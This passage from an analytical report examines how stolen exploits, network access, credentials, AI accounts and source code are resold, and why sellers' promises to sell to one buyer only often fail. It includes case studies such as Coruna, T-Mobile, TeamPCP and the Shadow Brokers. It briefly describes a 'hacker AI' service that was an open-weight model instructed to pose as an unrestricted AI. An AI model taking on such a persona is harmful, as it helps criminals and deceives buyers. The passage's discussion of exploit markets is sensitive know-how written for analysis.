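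The evidence that these users had the same code is strong. In all three cases, the exploits arrived through the same JavaScript framework, a set of scripts that identified the visitor's iPhone model and iOS version and chose a suitable exploit. Google first saw this framework in February 2025. It found that the Russian group's copy was identical and delivered the same exploits.

A shared framework is much better evidence of copying than a shared flaw. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an earlier hacking campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, or one can read about it after the other's attack becomes public, but they are very unlikely to write the same framework by chance. However, Google recovered the complete kit only from the Chinese group, so the other two groups may not have had all 23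 exploits.

The copies evidently kept working as they spread. The Chinese group used the exploits to install software that stole from cryptocurrency wallets, which Google would not expect a surveillance company to do. This fits Manea's assumption that all copies of a file are equally good, since the group put the kit to a new use without any known help from its makers.

Google could not say how the kit reached these users. It wrote, "How this proliferation occurred is unclear", but thought the pattern suggested an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. That is a reasonable guess, but at least four explanations fit the same evidence:

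- Someone who had the kit, such as the developer, a broker or a customer, sold further copies.
- A holder shared it with an ally, a contractor or a colleague without selling it.
- Someone stole it from a holder, as Williams had stolen from Trenchant.
- Someone captured it in use. An attack through a website has to send the exploit to the victim's phone, so an observer who receives it can study it. Google recovered its own samples from live attacks.

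The Chinese group may have got its copy of the kit from a source closer to the developers, rather than by capturing it from an attack. In at least one place, the group deployed a debug version, meant for the developers' own testing, in which the exploits and their internal names were readable. The exploits also came with extensive documentation in native English. Someone who had captured the kit from an ordinary attack would more likely have had only the disguised version. But an earlier user could have deployed the debug version by mistake, and the group could have captured it then. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone paid for the copy.

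The three users also may not have got the kit in the order Google found them. Google dated their attacks, and the Chinese group could have had its copy before February 2025. Even if they did get it in that order, the Russian group may not have got it from the surveillance company's customer, because all three could have bought it from the same seller. The code would look the same whether they did that or the kit was resold from one user to the next. If the first buyer had paid for exclusivity, that difference would determine whether the seller or a buyer had broken a promise.

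It is also possible that nobody was still paying for exclusivity by then. The exploit that Google caught in February 2025 relied on a flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024. It still worked on iPhones that hadn't been updated, and there were enough of those to make a mass campaign worthwhile for thieves. But a holder who had guarded the kit while its flaws were secret would have had less reason to refuse a buyer once Apple had fixed them. Google's evidence doesn't show whether more than one of these users had the kit while its exploits were still zero-days.

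Fifteen days after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, about another iOS exploit chain that several groups of attackers had adopted. Two such reports in one month make it hard to dismiss Coruna as a fluke. But they don't show how often exploits spread, because widely used exploits are the easiest to catch.

### Whether Williams was the source of Coruna

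Some reporting suggests that Coruna came from Williams's employer. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Cole, of the phone security company iVerify, who told WIRED that the kit had "the hallmarks" of other code publicly attributed to the US government. Franceschi-Bicchierai then reported in TechCrunch's *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies in Ukraine* (2026) that L3Harris had probably designed it. His sources included two anonymous former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools and said that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna.

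If they are right, Williams is a natural suspect, though Trenchant's tools could also have leaked in other ways, including through a customer. Williams was stealing from Trenchant while Coruna's newest exploits still worked on up-to-date iPhones, and he sold to a Russian broker before a suspected Russian group used the kit. Franceschi-Bicchierai mentions the Williams case in *TechCrunch*, but Pixel Envy points out that how this kit leaked remains unclear. CyberScoop notes that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case.

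The court records don't show whether Coruna, the exploit kit that Google recovered, contains the eight stolen tools, because prosecutors have never said publicly what those tools attacked. They could have been exploits for iPhones, Android phones, browsers or something else. Trenchant also sold its products both as complete tools and as separate components, so the number of stolen items can't be compared with Coruna's 23 exploits. To find out, someone would have to compare the code of Items 1 to 8 with Coruna's.

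## Measurements of underground markets in access and data

Prosecutors and Google's researchers followed a few exploits from one user to the next. People who study underground forums see far more offers, but usually only what sellers chose to advertise. Three of the goods they have counted are access to a company's network, stolen logins or browser profiles, and copied databases. All three are easy to copy, but they differ in how much a second user harms the first.

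### Two intruders in one network

An initial access broker can sell the same password to ten gangs, but the gangs then have to share the network. If the company notices one of them, its staff will look for other intruders, change the passwords and close the way in for everyone.

Suppose a ransomware gang with a network to itself has an 80% chance of finishing its attack before anyone notices. If a second, equally careful gang is also inside, and both get thrown out if either is discovered, that chance falls to 64%. If the company will pay only one ransom and each gang is equally likely to collect it, the first gang's chance of getting paid is 32%, so it should be willing to pay up to two and a half times as much for sole access. These percentages are invented, and the real ones aren't known.

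John Gunn, chief executive of the authentication company Token, made a similar argument to The Register (2022). He predicted that brokers would charge a premium for first or exclusive rights to a target, because he thought victims of simultaneous attacks would be less likely to pay and might not be able to pay every attacker in full.

Only some intruders try to keep others out of a system they have compromised. Wixey's *Multiple attackers increase pressure on victims, complicate incident response* describes cases that the security company Sophos investigated. Cryptominers, programs that use a victim's computers to earn cryptocurrency, compete for the same processors, so they try to shut down rival malware, and some repair the flaw they entered through to keep others out. Ransomware gangs seem more tolerant. Three of them attacked one organisation within a few weeks through the same badly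 configured server, and Sophos later found files that all three had encrypted. The last gang to arrive also wiped the system's logs, which erased the traces of all three.

A buyer of network access can lock other intruders out and so get some exclusivity without having to trust the broker, which the buyer of a copied file can never do. But he has to find and close every other way in. The hacker in Group-IB's *Fxmsp* hid backdoors in his victims' backups, so he could return even after a company had changed its passwords and restored its systems. He could presumably also have returned after a customer had tried to lock everyone else out.

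### How many buyers a broker has

Fxmsp and his sales manager publicly advertised access to 135 companies in about two years. In January 2018, Fxmsp said he had 18 buyers. That October, other people on the forums learned that the pair were trying to sell access to the same network to several customers. The two stopped advertising and reportedly sold only to a small circle of clients, but by mid-March 2019 they were back on the forums. Group-IB reports only one ban, which Fxmsp had received earlier for offering targets in Russia. The forum lifted it after he deleted those offers.

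Repeat sales seem to be common. Computer Weekly's *‘Coopetition’ a growing trend among ransomware gangs* reports that, according to Sophos, brokers in many cases sell the same access many times to several buyers. "Many cases" is imprecise, though, and nobody seems to have counted how often a broker sells to only one customer.

A leaked database from RAMP, a Russian-language forum that the FBI seized in January 2026, gives a closer view of actual deals. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP* reports that the database, which covers November 2021 to January 2024, contains 333 offers of company access and 1,899 private conversations on all subjects. The busiest broker posted 41 offers and had 41 private conversations with possible buyers.

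We would expect a broker who sold each network once to have one conversation per offer. But several conversations could have concerned the same network, and the parties could have moved to another messaging service. Comparitech treats one exchange with three replies as a complete negotiation, though its description doesn't show that anyone paid. Some of the broker's contacts also resell access, so a network he sold once may still have reached several gangs.

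Some buyers on RAMP offered brokers a share of their profit, which Comparitech thinks was because they couldn't pay upfront. A broker paid this way has a reason not to sell to anyone else, as does a thief with a share in Ann's earnings.

Surveys of asking prices provide little evidence about exclusivity, and their averages depend heavily on a few expensive offers. Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company* describes a year-long survey by the threat intelligence firm KELA. *Initial Access Brokers, Russian Hacking Forums, and the Underground Corporate Access Economy*, by the security company Flare, covers one forum. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers five forums in the second half of 2025.

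| Survey | Where | Asking price for access to a company |
|---|---|---|
| KELA, in Dark Reading | Underground forums | Typically $1,000, with a mean of $5,400 |
| Flare | Exploit | $1,328 on average without outliers, in a range from $150 to over $120,000 |
| Rapid7 | Five forums together | $113,275 on average |
| Rapid7 | RAMP alone | Almost $6,400 on average |

A year earlier, Rapid7's average was $2,726. Much of the jump comes from DarkForums, which Rapid7 had not surveyed before and where sellers ask far more than elsewhere. Asking prices rose sixfold on Exploit, although the companies whose access was for sale were much smaller, and halved on BreachForums. All these figures are asking prices, so they don't show what buyers paid or how many buyers there were.

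In the surveys, a few sellers posted most of the offers. Seven sellers posted 55% of the offers that Flare counted on Exploit, and two users posted 79% of those that Rapid7 counted on RAMP. Sellers who post that often have a reputation to protect.

### A market that sells each profile once

A stolen password alone often fails, because many websites also check whether the visitor's browser looks familiar. Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, described a Russian market that got around this by selling user profiles. Each profile contained a victim's passwords, cookies, and the technical details needed to imitate the victim's browser. Malware on the victim's computer kept the profile up to date. The market, which they call IMPaaS.ru, admitted members by invitation and offered more than 260,000 profiles.

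The site removes a profile from its list when a customer buys it. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, used this rule to count sales, which outsiders can rarely do. They recorded a sample of new profiles each night and checked over the next six days which had disappeared. They didn't count a profile as sold if it reappeared, because customers can also reserve a profile for half an hour. They filled gaps in their records with a statistical model and scaled up the results.

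The site listed an estimated 97,655 profiles between 21 January and 30 June 2021 and sold an estimated 20,000 to 28,000 of them, for about $25 to $27 each. Of the profiles that sold, 58% did so within a day, and after the sixth day a profile had almost no chance of selling. Counting every listing as a sale would overestimate the site's sales by a factor of between 3.5 and 5.

The site had good commercial reasons to keep its rule against selling a profile twice. A second sale would have earned about $27, while the site took in about $3,350 a day on the lower estimate, so losing one day's business would have cost it as much as 124 repeat sales would earn. It also had tens of thousands of unsold profiles to sell instead. A thief with a single file has no daily income to protect and no other stock to sell, so neither reason discourages a second sale.

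Campobasso and Allodi write that delisting ensures a profile is bought only once, but they could observe only the public list. The site's operators presumably still had the data after a sale, and a private sale to another buyer would not have appeared on the list.

The site also couldn't stop its customers from reselling. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) examined asking prices on Genesis Market, which sold similar goods, and found a median of $5 for access to one victim's information. Criminals advertised access to single online accounts for a median of $7, so a buyer who found one working account in a victim's data could recover what he paid by reselling it, and then sell the others.

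### Databases and password lists

Criminals generally trade leaked passwords in bulk. A list copied from one company's servers doesn't update itself, and Campobasso and Allodi note that an entry loses all its value once the user changes the password. They add that several criminals may use the same credentials, which leaves little for those who use them later. Websites also check the browser. Campobasso and Allodi cite research in which attackers who had also recorded the victim's browser details were 40 times more likely to succeed than those with leaked passwords alone.

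A password list should therefore become cheaper as it ages and as more people use it. Suppose it starts with 1,000 working passwords and users change 5% of the remaining ones each month. After a year, 540 still work. If three buyers in turn have each used up a fifth of the working passwords they found, about 277 are left. The next buyer should pay little more than a quarter of the original price, and competition between the earlier buyers pushes the price down further.

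Other kinds of data last longer. People rarely change their names and never change their dates of birth. When one spy reads a customer database, that doesn't make it less useful to another, so for spies the database is almost as non-rival as a file of weights.

Records of price falls are scarce. Group-IB describes a seller on the forum exploit.in who claimed to have the customer database and source code of DDoS-Guard, a company that protects websites from attack. He started the auction at $500,000 and soon cut the price to $350,000, but nothing suggests that copies had already spread. He offered no sample, had no reputation on the forum and had deposited no money there, so buyers had good reason to doubt that the data was real. Those doubts probably explain the price cut better than resale does. Measuring the effect of resale would require following one database through several sales, which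 is rarely possible in this trade.

### What cheating does to prices

Researchers in the 2000s saw stolen card numbers offered in open chat channels for between 50 cents and $12, even when thousands of dollars were available on the card. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio argued that prices were this low because buyers expected the sellers to cheat them.

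They relied on George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market, in which only the seller knows whether a car is any good. Suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $8,000, only owners who value their cars below that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $4,000 to its owner and $6,000 to a buyer, so nobody pays $8,000. If the price falls to $6,000, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. This continues until nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

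The seller is also the only one who knows whether a sale is exclusive. Herley and Florêncio note that the buyer of a bank login needs to be the only one using it, and that nothing prevents the seller from selling it many times. If five people buy the login to an account with $2,000 in it, and each is equally likely to empty the account first, the login is worth at most $400 to each. A buyer could shut out the others by changing the password, but most banks would then email the account's owner.

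As in the exploit trade, a dishonest seller can charge less for a promise of exclusivity than an honest one can. If buyers can't tell the two apart and offer little extra for exclusivity, the honest seller earns more by selling openly to several people. The remaining promises of exclusivity then come mostly from sellers who don't intend to keep them.

In the chat channels, many sellers, known as rippers, took the money and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio describe the resulting loss as a tax on every deal. In their example, a stolen card would bring in $350 if banks did nothing, but banks stop 90% of the fraud, so a real card is worth $35. It sells for $3.50. If buyers insist on doubling their money, they must get back an average of $7 per card bought, which means that only one card in five is real. Out of every 1,000 sales, honest sellers then receive $700 and rippers $2,800.

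The 80% share of rippers depends on these assumptions. If banks stopped 98% of the fraud, a real card would be worth $7, and buyers paying $3.50 could double their money with no rippers in the market. Herley and Florêncio also point out that none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale, so none could measure cheating directly.

"Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver" (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) concludes that the underground economy has two tiers. Criminals who have found reliable partners keep dealing with them and avoid the "ripper tax", the money lost to cheats, while newcomers and cheats meet in the open channels. If so, researchers are least likely to see the deals of the sellers most likely to keep a promise of exclusivity.

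### What forums can enforce

Herley and Florêncio blamed the cheating partly on the lack of any barrier to entry. A ripper could change his nickname and start again, and a buyer couldn't get a refund. Some later forums make a name much harder to replace. Getting into the Russian forum studied in Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) took about six months. Its administrators checked applicants' backgrounds and wanted evidence that they controlled accounts on related forums and had been active there. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) covers 23 underground communities. The researchers entered one by invitation and paid to join two others, and another asked them about their technical knowledge and motives.

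A ban is a harsher penalty when a new identity takes months to build, and it may extend beyond one forum. The spokesman of the ransomware group LockBit, who had experienced this himself, told Analyst1 that anyone banned from one Russian-language forum is automatically excluded from others. A supplier who had given LockBit access to a victim complained on one forum, and a moderator ruled that the group owed the supplier 10% of what it had earned from the attack. LockBit refused to pay, and although the forums could exclude the group, they couldn't collect the money for the supplier.

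Forums also run their own escrow. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) found that exploit.in encourages, and sometimes requires, its members to use its escrow service, called a *garant*. The forum had already banned an earlier account of the DDoS-Guard seller for refusing to use it. Escrow protects buyers from sellers who never deliver, but it doesn't prevent a seller from selling the same file again.

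Buyers depend on a seller's reputation to protect them against repeat sales, but that reputation suffers only if somebody notices the cheating. A gang that bought access to a network may find a rival inside it, and the buyer of a bank login may find the account empty. The buyer of a database, however, can use it for years without learning that others have it too. Forum discipline therefore works worst for files, because a seller can resell a file without affecting the first buyer's copy.

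Sellers of crypters, tools that disguise malicious software from antivirus programs, can more easily offer exclusivity. If too many customers share a disguise, antivirus companies are more likely to learn to recognise it, and the customers will notice. The seller can also make a new disguise for each customer. On exploit.in, sellers have asked $8,000 to $12,000 a month for an exclusive version. On another forum, HackForums, prices ranged from about $20 for a single use to $550 for a lifetime subscription with a private version. The forums and products differ too much to calculate an exclusivity premium from these prices, but the prices show that sellers expect some customers to pay a lot to avoid sharing.

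### Stolen access to AI models

Google's threat researchers found that in 2026 criminals were selling access to AI models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported. The best subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6. AI companies look for such misuse and block accounts, so some sellers guarantee access and replace blocked accounts for free.

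Criminals also sell stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge each request to the key's owner. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* covers a study by the security company Bitsight of 16 forums from February to August 2026. One seller was offering a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. Bitsight also found a reseller asking $0.053 per million tokens of input to the Chinese model GLM, 95% less than the official price. These offers don't show how much anyone sold.

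A stolen account is rival in much the same way as access to a network. It has a usage limit or a bill that its owner may notice, and two customers reach that limit sooner than one. If Ann pays $6 a month for a stolen account and gives Bob the password, they have to share what the account allows, and the extra activity may get it blocked, in which case Ann needs the seller again. She can't copy the model behind the account because she receives only its answers.

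A buyer who has the model's weights and the hardware to run them has no reason to pay the seller again unless he offers something new, such as a later version. Someone selling access can charge a buyer every month because the developer still controls the model and can cut the buyer off.

Repeat payments don't protect the access seller from competition, since anyone who steals more accounts can undercut him. He also needs a steady supply of stolen accounts so he can honour his guarantee by replacing one, much as Toropov could replace a patched exploit.

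A customer who rents access has to trust the seller for as long as she uses it, because he can change what she gets. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who sell American models to developers in China, sometimes offering Anthropic's Claude for as little as 10% of the usual price. Some of them send requests to a cheaper model than the customer chose. The German research centre CISPA tested a service sold as "Gemini-2.5" on medical exam questions, and it got 37% right, compared with about 84% through Google's own service. Middlemen also keep logs of customers' requests, which they can sell repeatedly, unlike the access. Much of this account comes from interviews and circumstantial evidence gathered by the think tank ChinaTalk, and nobody has independently verified all of it.

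Some sellers don't even have stolen access. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that underground sites sold supposed "hacker AI" services for $60 to $700. Researchers from Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one and found an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pose as an AI without restrictions. The service's advertised ability to scan for weaknesses and write malware that changes its form was made up, and it mostly repeated public articles about security.

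About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users paid. They could test the answers but had no direct way to see which model produced them. The seller kept the file and sold only access to it, so he could charge for a model that anyone can download for free. If he had handed over the weights, a customer could have compared them with Mistral's published files and found that they were the same.

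## Case reports: attempts to sell a stolen file to one buyer

Forum listings record what sellers promised, but for a few stolen files, court records, company statements or later leaks also give some idea of what happened next. The best documented of these files is a customer database stolen from the American mobile operator T-Mobile in 2021, because prosecutors later charged the man who handled the payment.

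### T-Mobile pays for its own data

On 11 August 2021, someone using the name SubVirt advertised a recently stolen American database on RaidForums, a forum where members traded hacked data. He put the number of records at 124 million in the post's title, then changed it to 30 million three days later. He asked for six bitcoin, then worth about $270,000, according to HotHardware's *Court Records Reveal T-Mobile Paid RaidForums Hackers* (2022). T-Mobile soon acknowledged a breach affecting at least 40 million people.

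The US government described the sale in an affidavit supporting the extradition of Diogo Santos Coelho, the Portuguese man accused of running RaidForums. According to Vice (2022), the victim hired another firm to buy exclusive access to the database and keep it from criminals. The affidavit names neither company, but Vice identified the victim as T-Mobile from the timeline. An employee of the hired firm posed as an ordinary customer and paid about $50,000 in bitcoin for a sample. The firm then paid about $150,000 for the complete database, on condition that the seller, SubVirt, delete his copy.

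SubVirt's promise not to sell to anyone else seems to have failed. KrebsOnSecurity's *RaidForums Gets Raided, Alleged Admin Arrested* includes the government's allegation that "it appears the co-conspirators continued to attempt to sell the databases" after the purchase. The allegation covers attempts to sell, not a completed second sale, and doesn't identify which of the conspirators made them. If an accomplice already had a copy, the data would still have been on offer even if SubVirt had deleted his own. The US Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2022) dates the two payments to 17 and 22 August, but its account of the sale doesn't mention deletion or any later offers.

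T-Mobile still had its own customer records, so another copy was worth little to it beyond confirming what the thief had taken. It therefore paid nearly all of the $150,000 to keep the data from other people, much like the payments a seller can collect from parties who receive nothing. An ordinary buyer who loses exclusivity can still use the file, but T-Mobile had no other use for its copy.

### Why the middleman couldn't help

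The hired firm made both payments through RaidForums' "Official Middleman Service", an escrow service that Coelho ran for a fee. According to the US Department of Justice, he took the cryptocurrency from the buyer and the files from the seller, checked the files, and released both once the two sides were satisfied. Like any escrow, this secured delivery, but it could not make the seller delete remaining copies, because Coelho had no money left to withhold after the exchange.

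A longer escrow wouldn't have solved the problem either. If Coelho had kept holding the $150,000 and another customer had offered the same amount, SubVirt would have broken even by selling again, even if he was certain to lose the deposit. With any chance of the second sale going unnoticed, he would have come out ahead. The database also contained Social Security numbers and dates of birth, which stay useful for decades, but Coelho was in British custody by 31 January 2022, just over five months after the sale, according to the IRS's *United States leads seizure of one of the world’s largest hacker forums* (2022).

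Using the service also gave the files to another person who could copy them, and Coelho allegedly sold stolen data himself. According to the indictment, he arranged in March 2019 to be both seller and middleman in a deal with an undercover officer, then took about $4,000 in bitcoin and delivered nothing. The indictment doesn't accuse him of reselling T-Mobile's data, but the firm's hope of being the only holder depended on his honesty as well as SubVirt's.

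### One buyer for Mistral's code

In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 private repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) from the French AI developer Mistral AI. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the group wanted $25,000 and intended to sell to only one buyer. The group said it would publish everything if nobody bought the archive within a week.

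TeamPCP also invited Mistral to buy. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the group would either sell the files to the highest bidder or delete them if Mistral paid $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports a price of no more than $25,000, so the group seems to have been open to negotiation.

Mistral confirmed an intrusion but said that the affected data wasn't part of its core code repositories. It also said that the attackers hadn't compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments. A spokesperson told French media that the attackers had reached only non-critical repositories, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. Mistral had an interest in playing down the theft, but the whole archive was only about 5 gigabytes.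 The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 300 times as much space, so the archive can't have contained a model of that size.

Because of the threat to publish, a company that valued the code at $25,000 and didn't mind who else had it could wait a week and get it for free. The deadline put pressure only on someone who needed the code at once or would be harmed if others got it, and Mistral was the most obvious candidate. The offer therefore worked much like a ransom demand, even though strangers could also bid.

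A buyer had more reason to believe TeamPCP's threat to publish the archive than its promise to delete it after a sale. By publishing, TeamPCP would have lost only the chance of a later sale, and might have made its next threat more credible. Deleting the archive would have meant giving up money from further buyers, and nobody could have checked whether it had done so.

Public reports don't establish whether anyone bought the archive in May or whether TeamPCP published it. On 17 September, a new post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code looked a lot like the material from May, with at least four repository names in common.

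If it was the same code, the seller could have been TeamPCP, a buyer from May, or someone with a leaked copy. The seller might also have had no code, because Hackread had published 24 of the repository names in May and anyone could have copied a few into a new listing. Matching files would be much better evidence than matching names.

Australian police had charged two alleged members of TeamPCP three weeks before the September post and had also seized electronic devices, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). If the code in September was genuine, the searches had probably missed at least one copy. *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that police were still examining a large amount of seized data, which might eventually show whether the group kept the files it had offered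 to delete.

It isn't clear that any member of TeamPCP could have promised a buyer that the others would delete their copies. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, called the group "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" in KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), and said it had no single operator. If several members had copies, the one who negotiated with a buyer could delete his own but might have no control over the rest.

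### GitHub's code goes on sale more than once

Later in May, TeamPCP offered to sell internal code from GitHub, the service where developers store and share their work. The Hacker News (2026) reported an asking price of at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories. "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end", the group wrote, adding that it would leak the data for free if it found no buyer. GitHub said the attackers' claim of about 3,800 repositories was broadly consistent with its own investigation.

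TeamPCP then joined another criminal group, Lapsus$, in a sale at $95,000. On 13 June, Lapsus$ listed the repositories on its own leak site, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. Lapsus$ offered them to the highest private bidder and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them.

The June listing would have broken TeamPCP's promise if someone had bought the files in May. But the first offers may have failed, in which case there was no earlier buyer to cheat. Either way, a June buyer would have needed both groups to delete their copies, unless only one group had the files.

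TeamPCP also weakened its promise by writing in the first offer that its "retirement" was probably near. A seller who is about to retire can break one last promise without losing future customers. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026) reported in late July that Lapsus$ had announced it was disbanding, about six weeks after its own listing, so a buyer who later found another copy might have had nobody to complain to.

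TeamPCP released two files from the GitHub theft as a sample. GitGuardian (2026) found them informative about the service's structure, but a buyer could not tell from them, or from any sample, how many people already had the rest.

### The Shadow Brokers try four ways of selling

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. It published some of them for free to prove they were genuine, along with an encrypted archive that it said contained better ones, and then auctioned the password. Over the following year it tried several other ways to make money from the files.

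| Date | Offer | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Auction of the password to the highest bidder | No fixed price | About two bitcoin in bids by October, or just over $1,000 |
| October 2016 | Crowdfunding, with the password published for everyone if it reached the target | 10,000 bitcoin, or over $6 million | The group fell far short |
| December 2016 | Direct sale of individual tools | 1 to 100 bitcoin each, or 1,000 bitcoin for everything | The group announced in January that it was giving up |
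| April 2017 | Free release of the password and of further Windows tools | None | Anyone could download them |
| From June 2017 | Monthly subscription to new files | 100 Zcash at first, or over $20,000 | Total income unclear |

The group's bitcoin address had received about 10.5 bitcoin by the end of May 2017, when the group moved the money. It was then worth about $24,000. The subscription may have brought in more, but customers could pay in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts.

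The Shadow Brokers' auction gave bidders little reason to take part. Losing bidders wouldn't get their money back, and the auction had no fixed closing date. Bidders had seen some genuine tools but couldn't inspect the ones they were bidding for. The winner's exclusivity would also have been unusually easy to lose, because anyone could already download the encrypted archive, and either the group or the winner could have opened it to everyone by posting the password.

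The sellers gave up on exclusivity when they turned to crowdfunding. As in the prepay equilibrium, they collected money before releasing the file, but anyone who held back would not have to pay more later. A foreign intelligence service could contribute millions of dollars, or contribute nothing and get the same tools if others paid. The December price list let customers choose particular tools, but they still had to trust an anonymous group that was being watched around the world.

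At least one of the tools was effective despite those low takings. EternalBlue, one of the Windows exploits released in April, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May, although Microsoft had issued a patch in March. Some observers suspected that the Shadow Brokers worked for Russian intelligence and wanted to embarrass the United States more than they wanted money. If so, the failed sales are weak evidence of what a thief seeking the highest price could have earned.

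### Source code offered to one buyer

In February 2021 hackers attacked the Polish game developer CD Projekt, which refused to pay a ransom. A forum auction then offered source code for games including *Cyberpunk 2077* and *The Witcher 3*, with an opening bid of $1 million and a buy-now price of $7 million. KELA soon reported that the seller had closed the auction. The seller claimed to have accepted an offer from outside the forum, on condition that he not distribute the code further.

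In June CD Projekt announced that data from the attack was circulating online. If there was a buyer, they had exclusive possession for at most about four months. But no buyer has publicly come forward, and the seller may have invented one to avoid admitting that nobody would pay. The known facts are consistent with the seller breaking a promise of exclusivity, someone stealing the data from the buyer, or the auction never producing a sale.

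Hackers stole about 780 gigabytes of data from Electronic Arts in June 2021, including the source code of the football game *FIFA 21*. They reportedly hoped to sell it for $28 million. They failed to find a buyer, tried to get money from Electronic Arts instead, and published the data in July. A rival game company might have learned something from the code but could hardly have used it openly, and ordinary criminals had less use for it than for customers' card details. The price seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of exclusivity.

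The makers of malicious software sometimes sell their code too. In July 2020, the operator of Cerberus, a program that stole banking details from Android phones, auctioned the entire business, including its source code and customer list. Bidding started at $50,000, and a buyer could skip the auction by paying $100,000. The operator claimed a profit of $10,000 a month. If that was true, a buyer who became the only owner could recover $100,000 in ten months. Nobody bought it, and the source code later became available free on criminal forums. Buyers may have doubted the claimed profit, the promise to hand over the business, or their own ability to run it.

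In February 2024 a representative of the Knight ransomware group offered to sell the source code of the latest version of its ransomware to one buyer. He said selling it only once would preserve its value as a private tool, and gave priority to established forum members who could pay a deposit. He didn't publish a price. In June the security company Symantec reported that RansomHub, a new ransomware group, was using code very similar to Knight's. Symantec thought Knight's original developers were probably not running RansomHub and that someone had bought the code from them.

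This may be an exclusive sale that held, at least for a time. Ransomware leaves copies on victims' computers, so a second group that used the same code in attacks would probably attract notice too. But RansomHub could also have been one of several buyers, or have got the code through someone else. The seller had an advantage over an ordinary thief because buyers knew Knight from its attacks and had less reason to doubt that the code worked.

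| File | Asking price | Promise to the buyer | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile database, 2021 | Six bitcoin, or about $270,000 | The seller would delete his copy | The buyer paid about $200,000 in total, and the sellers apparently went on offering the data |
| Mistral repositories, 2026 | About $25,000, negotiable | One buyer only | A possible second listing in September |
| GitHub repositories, 2026 | At least $50,000, then $95,000 | One buyer, then deletion | Lapsus$ listed them again in June |
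| Shadow Brokers archive, 2016 | Highest bid | Only the winner would get the password | The group published the password free |
| CD Projekt source code, 2021 | $1 million to $7 million | No further distribution, according to the seller | Data circulating online by June |
| Electronic Arts source code, 2021 | $28 million | No known exclusivity terms | No buyer, then free release |
| Cerberus source code, 2020 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Handover of the whole business | No buyer, then free release |
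| Knight source code, 2024 | Not public | One buyer only | Probably sold, with no confirmed second sale |

The sellers in the Shadow Brokers, Electronic Arts and Cerberus cases couldn't find a buyer willing to pay their price, so they never had an exclusive buyer to whom they could keep or break a promise. Doubts about exclusivity may have contributed, but buyers also had to worry about whether the files were useful, whether the seller would deliver, and whether investigators were watching.

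### Victims who paid for deletion

Ransomware gangs make a similar promise when they offer to delete a victim's stolen data in return for payment. The victim keeps its own copy and wants the gang to give up the stolen one. Police can check whether the gang kept its promise if they seize its servers after the victim has paid.

In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took control of the systems of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups. LockBit depended on its reputation more than almost any thief selling a single file does, because future victims were less likely to pay if they thought it cheated. Investigators still found that it had kept at least some of the data belonging to victims who had paid. Those victims had no way of knowing this until the police found the data.

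The finding doesn't show how often LockBit broke its promises to delete data, because the agency didn't publish a rate. Leaving a copy on a server is also different from selling the data again. The gang may have been careless rather than dishonest, or may have kept the data in case it became useful later. Either way, the copy is a danger to a buyer who needs to be the only holder, because another criminal or a police force can obtain it.

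In December 2024 an attacker stole data from PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores records on millions of pupils. The company paid him and watched a video that appeared to show him deleting the data. In May 2025 someone used data from the same theft to demand money from several school districts. PowerSchool said the samples matched the data stolen in December and that it didn't believe there had been a new breach.

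The video may have been fake, or it may have shown the thief deleting one copy while another survived elsewhere. The schools may also have heard from someone other than the person PowerSchool paid. Which of these happened matters little to the schools, because the payment and the video hadn't ensured that the thief was the only other person with a copy.

### Sales that nobody hears about

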